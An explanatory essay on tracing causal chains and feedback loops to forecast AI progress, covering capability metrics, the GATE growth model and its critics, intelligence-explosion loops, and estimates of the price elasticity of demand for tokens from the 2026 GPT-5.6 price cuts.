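# Tracing causal chains in AI development: compute, models, automation and work as one system

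## What a causal chain is and why forecasters trace one

A causal chain is a series of causal claims in which the effect in one claim is the cause in the next. AI forecasters trace these chains because the things they want to predict, such as the price of using a model, the number of chips in data centres and the speed of research, affect one another.

A case from July 2026 includes most parts of a causal chain. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model, to improve the software that runs its models for customers. Sol rewrote the kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on the chips, which cut the cost of serving customers by 20%, according to OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026). The next day, the company lowered the prices of two smaller models in the same family by 20% and 80%. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance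 frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) presents these cuts as passing on the gains. Lower prices should increase use, which brings in revenue to pay for chips and research. These lead to a better model, which can then work on the serving software. In OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), Sarah Friar describes the company's business as much the same cycle.

Each step here is a *link*, a claim that a change in one variable changes another through a stated mechanism. The mechanism matters because someone can check it. "Prices fell because a company competing for customers passes on its savings" is a link, while "costs fell and then prices fell" is only a sequence of events. Links joined end to end make a chain, and a chain that returns to its starting point is a *feedback loop*. The July loop is reinforcing, which means it amplifies the first change. A balancing loop counteracts the first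 change. For example, heavier use strains the supply of chips, which makes chips more expensive and pushes the cost of running a model back up.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that most technologies arguably have feedback effects, and that AI has had them for a long time. Forecasters therefore learn very little from finding a feedback loop, and the hard part is estimating how strong it is.

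### The basic quantities

*Training* produces a model by adjusting its internal numbers until it does well on a large body of data. *Inference* is running the finished model to produce output, which companies measure and price in *tokens*, small units of text. Training, inference and the experiments researchers run to develop the next model all use *compute*, or computing capacity. A company with a fixed stock of chips has to divide them among these uses, so more efficient inference can free chips for research.

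*Algorithmic efficiency* is how little training compute it takes to reach a given level of capability. One simple measure is the training compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut that amount by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Spread evenly over seven years, that is a factor of 700^(1/7) ≈ 2.5 a year. They add that a fuller account would look at more than this one modest task.

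*Capability*, what a model can do, is the most awkward of these quantities to measure. Two measures recur in what follows.

The first is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. Single tests wear out once models score near the top, so the index combines 41 of them into one scale, as Epoch AI's *Overview* explains. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

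where C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test and a is how sharply the test separates models near that difficulty. Epoch AI estimates all three from a large table of results, then fixes the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) sits at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. Take ARC-AGI, a test with D = 145.4 and a = 0.21. A model at 150 should score 1 / (1 + e^(−0.21 × 4.6)) ≈ 0.72, or 72%. Points on the index are steps up a ladder of tests. A model at 160 is not "7% more capable" than one at 150, and nobody should read the index that way.

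The second measure is the time horizon, from the evaluation group METR. For most of its tasks, which are mainly in software, METR hires skilled people and records how long they take. It then gives the tasks to a model and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, in human time, at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. The horizon does not measure how long a model can work alone, and it does not mean that the model has an even chance on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

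*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put the doubling time at about seven months from 2019 to 2025, or growth of about 3.3 times a year (2^(12/7)). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months, or 8 times a year (2^3).

Both figures should be read with caution. As of January 2026, METR (2026) had measured how long humans take on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Both are tenfold jumps, so a constant doubling time need not mean constant progress.

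METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended work. One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful, Newsroom America reports. A causal chain that includes "capability" should therefore specify which tasks it means.

### Cheaper, or more worth doing

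One development can promote another in two ways. It can make the other cheaper, or it can raise the return to doing it.

OpenAI's serving software is an example of the first. The best settings for that software depend on the workload, and there were too many possible combinations to search systematically, so engineers used broad rules of thumb. OpenAI reports that with Sol, they could analyse the traffic, generate candidate settings and test them for each kind of work. Good settings had always been worth having, but finding them had taken too much labour.

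For the second, consider what a better model does to the value of a chip. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* supposes a chip that costs about 2 dollars an hour to run. If the model on it could do a knowledge worker's job, the chip might earn 20 or even 200 dollars an hour. The chip itself is unchanged, and it costs as much to make as before. But the margin on an hour of its time is now 18 dollars at the least, and companies will want a great many more of them. (The figures assume a model that can really do the whole job, which is a large assumption.)

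Prices help distinguish the two routes. When a product has become cheaper to produce, its price tends to fall as its quantity grows, whereas when it has become more valuable to buyers, its price holds or rises as quantity grows, at least until supply catches up. A forecaster who reads that chip sales have doubled can't tell from that alone which route was responsible, so the next step is to look up chip prices.

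A single improvement can take both routes. Friar argues that customers should count the cost of a successful outcome, including retries and oversight, instead of the price of a token. Suppose, for illustration, that one model costs 1 dollar an attempt and succeeds one time in five, while another costs 3 dollars an attempt and succeeds three times in four. On average, a success costs 1/0.2 = 5 dollars with the first model and 3/0.75 = 4 dollars with the second. The second model's greater capability therefore lowers the cost of a success, as a price cut would, even though each attempt costs more.

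### Other ways to forecast

Instead of tracing a causal chain, forecasters can extend a trend. This needs no theory and is a sensible default over short periods, but it fails when whatever produced the trend changes. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that the top score on the ECI has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. The older trend was at about 135.5 at the end of February 2025. Extending it 1.28 years to 9 June 2026 gives 135.5 + 1.28 × 6 ≈ 143. Claude Fable 5, released that day, scored 162.5, about 19 points higher. That difference is nearly as large as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

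Tracing a chain might not have predicted the invention of reasoning models either. But a forecaster who knew that the old slope depended on one way of turning compute into capability would have had reason to doubt it as soon as a second way appeared, without waiting a year for the data.

Another option is to ask experts. 80,000 Hours reports that experts put the chance that the "intelligence explosion" argument is broadly correct at 40–60%. According to this argument, AI that improves AI will set off a very rapid rise in capability. A number like that doesn't show the reasons behind it. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2025 workshop where participants with strong views fell into two clusters. One expected rapid progress towards highly automated research, and the other expected slower progress that would plateau early. The two groups held different assumptions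 about how AI research works, so an average of their answers may describe an outcome that neither group expects.

Well-informed people can also be wrong. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 times, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. His forecast was too low compared with METR's central estimate, but the two ranges meet at 1.3, so they don't flatly contradict each other.

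Forecasters can also use historical base rates, meaning how often comparable things have happened before. Most technologies, even revolutionary ones, do not set off runaway growth. An 80,000 Hours article gives the example of electric light, which mattered enormously but did not start a self-sustaining loop in which people kept buying more of it. The same article also describes economic growth rising from almost nothing before farming to perhaps 0.1% a year after it, and to more than 1% a year since the industrial revolution. Acceleration looks unlikely based on the last century alone, but it has happened at least twice in human history. Choosing between these comparisons requires a view on whether extra output produces extra workers and researchers, as it once did, and that is already a claim about a causal link.

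### What a chain adds, and what it costs

The main argument for tracing causal chains is that trends which depend on each other cannot safely be extended one at a time. 80,000 Hours puts the growth of leading AI companies' compute at 3 to 4 times a year and of their revenue at 4 to 5 times. If compute grows 3.5 times a year for three years, it grows 3.5³ ≈ 43-fold. Even assuming a unit of compute becomes 30% cheaper every year, the total cost would still be 43 × 0.7³ ≈ 15 times as large. A forecaster who projects this growth in compute and separately projects that revenue will level off has made two forecasts that cannot both be right, unless investors cover the difference for years.

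Chains also show which facts would change the forecast. For the loop in which AI improves its own algorithms, 80,000 Hours says that much depends on whether doubling research effort, with the number of chips fixed, would at least double the quality of the algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues list the data they would most like AI companies to publish, including how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the companies, how research spending is divided among people, data and compute, and what share of technical advances AI produces. OpenAI has begun to arrange its evidence in what is effectively a short chain. Its *Research acceleration* sorts internal measurements into the inputs to research, the research process and the resulting gains in capability. Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not settle the dispute between the two clusters, since each would interpret it through its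 own assumptions. That worry is fair, but writing down the links would at least require each side to say which one it doubts.

Tracing a chain also shows where an intervention would act. A limit on chip exports, or on electricity for data centres, affects the link from money to compute. It does not affect the link through which Sol cut serving costs by 20%, a saving that lets the same budget serve 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as much work. A rule that people must review AI-written code before a company uses it would act on that second link, without directly affecting chips.

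The main drawback of tracing a chain is that every added link can be wrong. If each of five links independently has an 80% chance of holding, the whole chain holds with probability 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33. Even the short chain from July 2026 has a doubtful link, the one from lower costs to lower prices. Besides the 20% saving, OpenAI reports a gain of more than 15% in token-generation efficiency from better speculative decoding, a technique in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check. If the two gains are separate and the second lowers cost in proportion, cost falls by about 30% (0.80/1.15 ≈ 0.70). But the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model, fell by 80%.

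Other savings that OpenAI did not quantify may account for part of the gap. But Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) also mentions growing pressure from cheaper Chinese models with downloadable weights, and notes that Sol got no price cut. Competition probably caused much of the price reduction that the simpler account attributes to the model.

### Where the method comes from

Economists reasoned like this about other technologies long before AI. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg argued from the 1960s onwards that inventions seldom bring much benefit on their own, because an advance in one part of a system exposes the limits of the next part. High-speed steel tools, for example, could cut metal so fast that manufacturers had to redesign the machines that held them.

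In 1995 Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg formalized the idea in their theory of general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine and the semiconductor. Improving such a technology makes invention more worth doing in the industries that use it, and those inventions in turn raise the return to improving the original technology.

The practice of simulating whole systems of feedback loops comes from Jay Forrester of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In the mid-1950s, managers at General Electric could not explain why employment at their appliance plants in Kentucky rose and fell on a three-year cycle. Forrester worked through the company's hiring and layoff rules by hand and showed that they could produce the cycle without any influence from the wider economy. This work grew into system dynamics, which models a system as accumulating stocks, the flows that change them,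 feedback and delay. *The Limits to Growth* (1972), the field's best-known product, forecast economic collapse in the twenty-first century under a wide variety of assumptions. Critics disputed the model's causal links, arguing that it left too little room for technical progress and for the response of prices to scarcity.

I. J. Good described this loop for AI in 1965, when he wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues argue that this may not happen if ideas become harder to find or a scarce input slows the loop. They credit Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric framework as an early formal model of the process. The framework links investment, compute, algorithms and the share of tasks that AI can perform, so that progress in each can feed the others. 80,000 Hours reports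 that by March 2025 Davidson thought the most likely outcome was three years of AI progress in one year, and that ten years of progress in one was possible. Cunningham and colleagues' own model, from September 2026, is a set of diagrams in which every arrow has an elasticity, the percentage change in one variable in response to a one percent change in another.

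## Choosing the variables and drawing the links

A link needs a measurable quantity at each end before anyone can estimate its elasticity, and many everyday claims about AI lack one. For example, "AI progress leads to investment" is probably true, but it leaves open which progress, whose money and how long the effect takes, so almost no evidence could count against it. Such a claim can be made testable by stating the question, setting the boundary and time span, choosing the variables, sorting them into stocks and flows, and only then drawing the links.

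### From a question to a list of variables

The question should contain a quantity and a date, because they help show which variables to leave out. For example, if the question is "If models improve faster than expected in 2027, how many more chips will AI companies have running at the end of 2029?", the analyst can leave out any variable that cannot carry an effect from the models to the chips by then. A question such as "Will AI keep getting better?" gives no basis for leaving anything out.

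Which variables can be taken as given depends on the time span, because loops take time to complete. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that it takes about three months to train a new leading model, whereas a new chip factory takes years to build. In one year, AI that improves its own software could therefore go through about four generations, while AI that helps to build chip factories would not complete its loop once. A one-year forecast can take the number of factories as given, but a forecast to 2029 has to account for how that number changes.

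The boundary also determines whose behaviour the map describes. In Cunningham and colleagues' diagrams, "output" can stand for a country's GDP or a single AI company's revenue. A map of the whole industry needs the price of chips as a variable, because buying more chips across the industry moves their price, whereas one company can usually buy more without affecting it much.

Each variable should be something that can rise or fall, measured in a unit that two people who disagree about AI would both accept. In the example, "AI progress" becomes the ECI score of the best available model, and "investment" becomes dollars spent on chips per year. Some variables matter even though nobody outside the AI companies can measure them. For example, Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much these companies spend on inference for their own research. Keeping such a variable and marking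 its value as a guess is better than dropping it, because dropping it amounts to guessing that it has no effect.

The next step is to distinguish stocks from flows. A *stock* is an amount that exists at a given moment, such as the number of chips installed. A *flow* is the rate at which something adds to or drains a stock, such as the number of chips added per year. The two can usually be told apart by their units, because a flow's unit includes "per year" or "per month".

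Once the variables are chosen, the analyst can draw the links between them. Each link needs a sign (whether more of the cause produces more or less of the effect), a mechanism, an actor and a delay. The actor is easy to forget, but if nobody can name the person or company whose decision carries the effect, a link is usually missing.

One of the rules John Sterman of MIT gives in The Systems Thinker's *Fine-Tuning Your Causal Loop Diagrams* is that a link whose sign seems to depend on circumstances is normally two links. A higher price for a product, such as AI tokens, brings in more revenue per unit sold but reduces the number of units sold, so "price affects revenue" needs two arrows with opposite signs.

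Sterman also insists that arrows stand for causes, not correlations. Ice-cream sales rise and fall with the murder rate because hot weather drives both. In AI, a large funding round can pay for both chips and researchers. Compute and algorithmic efficiency would then rise together even if neither affected the other.

### Taking one vague arrow apart

With these rules, "AI progress leads to investment" turns into at least four links. The delays in the table are rough.

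| Link (all positive) | Mechanism | Who acts | Delay | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability → revenue | Models do more of the work that customers will pay for | Customers | Months | Revenue grows no faster after large gains in capability |
| Capability → funds raised | Investors expect larger profits later | Investors | Weeks to months | Companies raise no more money, on no better terms, after a strong release |
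| Revenue and funds raised → chip orders | Companies want compute to train and run models | AI companies and cloud providers | Months | The money goes to salaries, data or reserves |
| Chip orders → chips added per year | Factories make the chips and data centres install them | Chip makers, builders and electricity suppliers | Many months, or years if it takes new factories | Orders rise and deliveries don't |

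The first two links have very different consequences. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies fund most of their spending with outside investment rather than revenue, and that this investment depends largely on what investors expect. Spending on chips can therefore rise well before customers pay for better models, and it can fall because investors change their minds, even if the models stay the same. Neither possibility is visible in the single vague arrow. Cunningham and colleagues would like to see credible estimates of how financing costs respond to gains in capability, which are needed as evidence for the second link.

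### Causal loop diagrams and Richardson's criticism

These links are usually drawn in a *causal loop diagram*, where arrows marked plus or minus join the variable names. A common shortcut for classifying a loop is to count its minus signs. An even number, including zero, means the loop is reinforcing, and an odd number means it is balancing. Sterman prefers to trace a small change all the way round the loop, because it is easy to mislabel a link or miscount the signs.

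Causal loop diagrams are popular because they fit on a page and people without mathematical training can argue about them. But in 1986 the system dynamics researcher George Richardson pointed out that they hide the difference between stocks and flows. His *Problems in Causal Loop Diagrams Revisited* (1997) repeats the criticism, using an epidemic as an example.

In a simple epidemic model where nobody recovers, the infection rate is a flow and the number of sick people is a stock. A diagram would join them with a positive arrow, which many guides define as "the two change in the same direction". But when the infection rate falls late in the epidemic, the number of sick people keeps rising, because each new infection still adds to it. Richardson argues that every complete feedback loop contains at least one stock, so at least one arrow in every loop will mislead in this way.

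The same mistake is easy to make with chips. Suppose AI companies start with 10 million chips and buy fewer each year. Epoch AI's technical paper *GATE* (2025) uses an estimate that computing hardware loses around 30% a year to failure and obsolescence, so assume 30% of the opening stock retires each year.

| Year | Chips added (millions) | Chips retired (millions) | Installed at year end (millions) |
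|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | 15 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 | 17.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.3 × 17.5 = 5.25 | 18.25 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.3 × 18.25 ≈ 5.48 | 17.77 |

In year 2, purchases fall by 12.5%, but the number of installed chips still grows by 17%. The stock starts to shrink only in year 4, when retirements exceed purchases. A forecaster who took the positive arrow to mean "same direction" would have predicted a decline in compute two years too early, and probably a slowdown in research too.

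One simple remedy Richardson favours is to let a plus sign on an arrow into a stock mean "adds to" and a minus sign mean "subtracts from", with a box around the stock as a reminder. Another is to draw stocks as tubs and flows as pipes. Some modellers instead define the sign by comparison with what would otherwise have happened. For example, if companies had bought more chips in year 2, they would have had more at the end of that year. This definition is correct, and making the comparison is a good habit with any causal claim, but Richardson objects that careful wording hides the accumulation that explains the behaviour.

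Cunningham and colleagues, who cite the 1986 paper, use a separate symbol for accumulation. In their diagrams, algorithmic efficiency is a stock and algorithmic improvements are the flow into it. If the improvements came half as fast next year, efficiency would still rise.

### GATE as a worked map

GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model), which Epoch AI released in March 2025, is a causal map with an equation for every link. Its three modules cover AI development, automation and the wider economy.

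The development module turns money into *effective compute*, which is raw compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software running on it. The money goes to new hardware, to research on better hardware and to research on better software. Leaving aside a distant limit set by waste heat, the rule for the stock is

yearly change in C = (g × C) − (0.3 × C) + (I × H × S)

where C is effective compute, g is the growth rate of software efficiency, I is effective spending on new hardware, H is the compute that a dollar buys and S is software efficiency. The first term applies to the whole stock and the last only to new purchases. Better software therefore improves every chip already installed, while better chip designs improve only the chips that companies buy from then on.

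With 100 units of installed compute, 50 units of new purchases and no retirement, doubling software efficiency gives 2 × (100 + 50) = 300 units, while doubling hardware efficiency gives 100 + (2 × 50) = 200.

Companies also get less compute for their money when they spend it quickly. *GATE* assumes that the cost of expanding compute rises more than quadratically with the speed of expansion, partly because a chip factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from construction to production.

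The automation module receives the effective compute and divides it between training and inference. Training determines which tasks AI can do, and inference determines how many "digital workers" can do them, although extra inference can also let a model do harder tasks. In one of the paper's examples, allowing 100 times as much inference has the same effect on capability as 100^(1/2) = 10 times as much training.

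Between a starting threshold and full automation, the share of tasks that AI can do rises with the logarithm of compute. Suppose the share starts at 10% and full automation takes 10,000 times the threshold compute, or four tenfold increases. Each tenfold increase then adds 90/4 = 22.5 percentage points, so a hundredfold increase brings the share to 55%.

The economic module combines digital workers, human workers, capital and land to produce output. A "social planner", an imaginary decision-maker who wants to maximize people's consumption over time, divides the output between consumption and investment. The part invested in AI feeds back into the development module.

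### What GATE predicts, and what its reviewers said

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the post that announced the model, reports that growth during automation runs at 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3%, or roughly 6% to 60% a year. Potlogea and Ho's *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025) finds that, with the default settings, growth can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks, and passes 30% a year when the share is between 50% and 70%.

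They also tried three additions that should slow growth: developers who capture only part of the value of their research, investors who are unsure how far automation can go, and workers who cannot move to new tasks. With all three included, growth was still 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks.

Epoch AI's documentation describes the model's numbers as conditional forecasts, which depend on the assumptions the user chooses. Potlogea and Ho call the default figure of 23% growth for 2027 extremely unlikely.

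GATE's planner would have invested 25 trillion dollars in AI in 2025, about 24% of world output. That is 200 times the yearly average for the Stargate project, which OpenAI announced as 500 billion dollars over four years, or 125 billion a year. Potlogea and Ho compare the planner's figure for one year with Stargate's four-year total, which makes the gap look only 50-fold.

The planner invests so much partly because the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would capture much of that. Limiting what developers capture and making investors uncertain lowers the planner's investment only to about 15% of world output. Potlogea and Ho say they cannot explain the remaining gap, and they take it as some evidence that the world is investing too little. The gap seems more likely to come from the map itself, because GATE replaces the customers, investors, AI companies and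 chip makers in the table above with one planner who, in the default version, knows exactly how much compute full automation will take.

The economist Ben Golub, one of two main reviewers commissioned by Epoch AI, admired GATE's distinction between hardware and software and knew of no earlier model that made it. But in his review, which Epoch AI published, he objected that GATE uses a single fixed number for how far human and AI work depend on each other, even though AI that assists experienced workers today might supervise or replace them later. He also wanted to see taxes, subsidies and other departures from the planner's choices, more discussion of the new tasks that automation creates, and a version in which efficiency gains level off in an S-curve.

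Golub's objection to the phrase "labour accumulation" is about stocks and flows. A digital worker is a running copy of a model, which a company can switch on or off at will. He argues that the things that accumulate are algorithms and chips. The technical paper acknowledges in a footnote that the phrase is a metaphor, but maintains that other ways of modelling the same process would give similar predictions. It also acknowledges that it treats human and AI work too simply, and says it uses a planner to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI markets work.

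Greenblatt thought GATE was far too conservative, mainly because it effectively ignores superhuman performance at research. The input to research in GATE is money, so an AI that is twice as good at research improves software no faster unless it first raises economic output and the planner spends some of the gain on research. Greenblatt saw nothing in GATE that lets AI speed up the building of chip factories. He also noted that it leaves out the compute companies use for experiments, which he believed was more than they used for training or for useful inference.

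The paper defends its approach by arguing that total spending can cover both human and AI researchers. That doesn't answer the objection, because a dollar would also buy more research as AI improved. Potlogea and Ho nearly concede the point when they say that GATE could produce a rapid, software-only improvement in AI only if the whole economy were allowed to grow at absurd rates, such as more than 1,000% a year.

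They are also somewhat reassured that critics attack the model from both sides. This is a weak defence, since omissions that bias the model in opposite directions may differ in size and so may not cancel out. They have a stronger case for their more modest conclusion that it is hard to justify being nearly certain either that explosive growth will happen or that it won't.

### The same system with a different boundary

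Forethought draws its boundary around AI and the chip industry, leaving out the rest of the economy. It identifies three loops within that boundary. In the software loop, AI does the work of researchers at AI companies. In the chip-technology loop, AI does the research of firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, which design chips or develop the technology to make them. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build and run the factories and mine the raw materials.

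| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room to increase effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months, to train a new model | About 50% | 10¹² times |
| Chip technology | Many months, to adapt factories and make a stock of chips | About 65% | 10⁶ times |
| Chip production | Years, to build factories | About 80% | 10⁵ times, using energy captured on Earth |

Forethought stresses that these figures are very rough, and the chances assume full automation and no obstacles such as regulation. Even so, they show a trade-off in choosing a time span, because the fastest loop is also the one least likely to keep accelerating on its own.

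All three of Forethought's loops have counterparts in GATE, where software efficiency, hardware efficiency and the stock of compute are separate variables. In GATE, these increase when the planner spends part of the economy's output on them, whereas the work of AI systems and robots drives Forethought's loops, without anyone having to sell anything or persuade an investor.

The choice of boundary can therefore determine the answer in advance. Forethought's software loop allows AI progress to speed up sharply next year with the same chips and an ordinary economy, while GATE almost rules it out, though neither result is evidence about the world. For the question about chips in 2029, GATE's boundary is the better starting point because it includes the money that connects better models to chip orders.

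### When one variable has to become two

Both maps treat capability as a single quantity. Cunningham and colleagues show where that fails by separating *narrow* capabilities, which help improve AI algorithms, from *broad* ones, which raise economic output. Only narrow capabilities feed back into AI research, and the condition for that loop to sustain itself does not depend on broad capabilities. Algorithmic efficiency could therefore accelerate while the economy carried on much as before.

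This could happen because AI improves fastest at work that is easy to check. Testing whether a program runs faster is quick, but judging a business plan may take years. Suppose that in one year narrow capability rises by 20 points on some scale and broad capability by 4. An index that weights them equally rises by 12, and a forecaster who used it to predict both revenue and AI's help with research would expect too much revenue and too little help.

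A survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues gives some sign of such a gap. Of the more than 5,000 executives surveyed, nine in ten reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. Slow adoption could explain this equally well, so the survey is weak evidence about what the models can do. Cunningham and colleagues also call their clean division a strong simplification. Mathematics and programming are easy to check and have economic value of their own, and progress on narrow tasks may spill over into broader ones.

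Splitting a variable is worthwhile when its parts drive different links and can change separately, but each new variable needs its own data. Splitting capability into broad and narrow clearly matters for the chips of 2029, because customers pay for broad capability, while investors may respond to narrow results, such as a model that speeds up its developer's research, long before the broad ones arrive.

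## Putting a number on a link: cheaper AI and the demand for it

Once the links in a chain have signs and mechanisms, the analyst has to estimate their strength. The link from cheaper AI to heavier use is a good place to start, because prices are public and one large marketplace publishes how many tokens its customers use. The strength of this link also determines whether a price cut raises or lowers the money available for chips.

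The usual measure is the *price elasticity of demand*:

elasticity = (% change in quantity bought) / (% change in price)

If a 1% price cut raises token use by 1.5%, the elasticity is −1.5. Since people nearly always buy more when the price falls, economists often drop the minus sign and call this an elasticity of 1.5.

### When a price cut raises spending

Spending is price times quantity, and for small changes the percentages add. With an elasticity of 1.5, a 1% price cut changes spending by about −1% + 1.5% = +0.5%. In general, if e is the size of the elasticity,

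% change in spending ≈ (% change in price) × (1 − e)

A price cut makes the first factor negative, so spending rises only if the second factor is also negative, which happens when e is greater than one. If e equals one, the extra use offsets the lower price and spending stays the same.

AI prices often change by too much for this approximation. Suppose a price falls by 90% and use rises 14-fold, or by 1,300%. Dividing the percentages gives 1,300/90 ≈ 14. But if the price then goes back up (a rise of 900%) and use drops to where it started (a fall of 93%), the same division gives 93/900 ≈ 0.1. Logarithms remove the problem:

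e = ln(new quantity / old quantity) / ln(old price / new price)

This gives an elasticity of ln 14 / ln 10 ≈ 1.15 in both directions. For simplicity, the calculation assumes the same elasticity at every price in between, which is probably not quite true.

### Tokens, money and compute

William Stanley Jevons, a Victorian economist, predicted in *The Coal Question* (1865) that Britain would burn more coal as its steam engines improved, because people would find new uses for the cheaper power. The *Jevons paradox* is the general claim that using a resource more efficiently increases total use of it. The resource in AI is compute, but people also invoke Jevons when customers use more tokens or spend more money. These are different claims, because compute, tokens and spending don't always rise together.

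Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, derive the condition for the paradox in a competitive market where price equals cost. There, spending and resource use rise together, and only if elasticity exceeds one. The result depends on the price falling by as much as the cost, but OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% when the largest saving it had reported was 20%. The table shows the effect of an 80% price cut at different elasticities, with all amounts relative to those before the cut.

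| Elasticity | Tokens used | Money spent | Compute used, if each token needs 80% less | Compute used, if each token needs 20% less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5^0.5 ≈ 2.24 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.79 |
| 1.0 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 1.5 | 5^1.5 ≈ 11.2 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 8.94 |

In the top row, which has the smaller saving, customers spend less than half as much as before, but the company needs 79% more compute to serve them. A forecaster who used spending to estimate chip demand would wrongly predict a fall.

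Tokens are also an unreliable guide to compute. An AI agent works through a task in many steps and resends the same instructions and history to the model at each one. OpenAI stores the computation for the repeated part and reuses it. Before August 2026, Sol, the flagship model, cost 5 dollars per million fresh input tokens and 50 cents per million stored ones, according to a price table posted under VeitB's *20% price reduction for GPT 5.6 Sol* (2026) on OpenAI's developer forum. A customer who moves work from Sol to Luna may also use more tokens but less compute, since Luna, a small model, presumably does less arithmetic per token.

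### The GPT-5.6 discounts

OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers can reach many companies' models through one connection. Its *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* analyses the summer's price cuts by comparing daily token use from 8 to 26 July with use from 27 July to 14 August. During the second period, OpenRouter customers got 50% off Luna and the mid-range Terra. On 30 July OpenAI also cut its list prices by 80% for Luna and 20% for Terra, and the 50% discount then applied to the reduced prices. Sol stayed at full price until 17 August, so it serves as a rough control.

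If the final discounts had applied for the whole period, the calculation would be:

| | Luna | Terra | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price paid, relative to before | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 1 |
| Daily tokens, relative to before | 13.8 | 5.6 | 1.11 |
| Elasticity | ln 13.8 / ln 10 ≈ 1.1 | ln 5.6 / ln 2.5 ≈ 1.9 | none |
| Spending, relative to before | 13.8 × 0.10 ≈ 1.4 | 5.6 × 0.40 ≈ 2.2 | 1.11 |

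Both elasticities are above one, and customers spent more on both models. At face value, this suggests the price cuts paid for themselves, but that reading needs checking.

The table slightly understates the average price because the discount was only 50% for the first 3 of the 19 days, but correcting for this barely changes the elasticity estimates. With a constant elasticity e, Luna's average use would be (3 × 2^e + 16 × 10^e)/19. Setting this equal to 13.8 gives e ≈ 1.2, and the same method gives about 1.9 for Terra.

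The age of the models matters more. All three went on sale on 9 July, so the "before" period includes a day when nobody could buy them and the first weeks when developers were still trying them out. Use of a new model tends to grow at any price. A crude correction is to divide the growth in use of Luna and Terra by Sol's growth factor of 1.11, which lowers the elasticity from 1.14 to 1.09 for Luna and to about 1.8 for Terra. But this assumes that the cheap models would have spread at the same pace as the flagship, which there is good reason to doubt.

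When the OpenRouter discount ended on 14 August, the prices of Luna and Terra there doubled. Based on the elasticities in the table, use of Luna should have fallen to 2^−1.14 ≈ 0.45 of its previous level, and use of Terra to 2^−1.88 ≈ 0.27. But combined use over the next six days averaged 1.38 times the level during the discount. In a later thread on X, OpenRouter attributed this mostly to "a few whales", meaning very large customers. About 32% of the customers who had used the models during the discount used them afterwards. Six days is a short period, and a handful of companies building a product on Luna could outweigh everyone else's response to the price. But those companies may also account for part of the 13.8-fold rise, and if they would have come without the discount, the elasticities in the table wrongly include their tokens as a response to it.

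Price clearly had some effect. Sol's use had hardly moved for weeks, then jumped as soon as it got its own 50% discount on 17 August. So cheaper AI increases demand, but the size of the effect is still uncertain.

### Where the extra tokens came from

An elasticity measured for one model includes demand from customers who switched from other models. OpenRouter reports that Luna and Terra's combined share of tokens on the platform rose from 0.7% to 7.8%, a gain of 7.1 percentage points. The share held by other companies' models fell by 5.3 points, equal to about three quarters of that gain.

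Suppose three quarters of Luna's extra tokens had moved over from rivals. If Luna's original use and price are both set to 1, customers now buy 13.8 units at 0.10 each, so they spend 0.38 more on Luna than before, and OpenAI's revenue from it rises by that amount. Customers used to buy 9.6 of the 12.8 extra units from rivals. Even if those rivals had charged only 0.10 per unit, the same as discounted Luna, customers would now spend 0.96 less with them, and total spending on AI would fall by 0.58.

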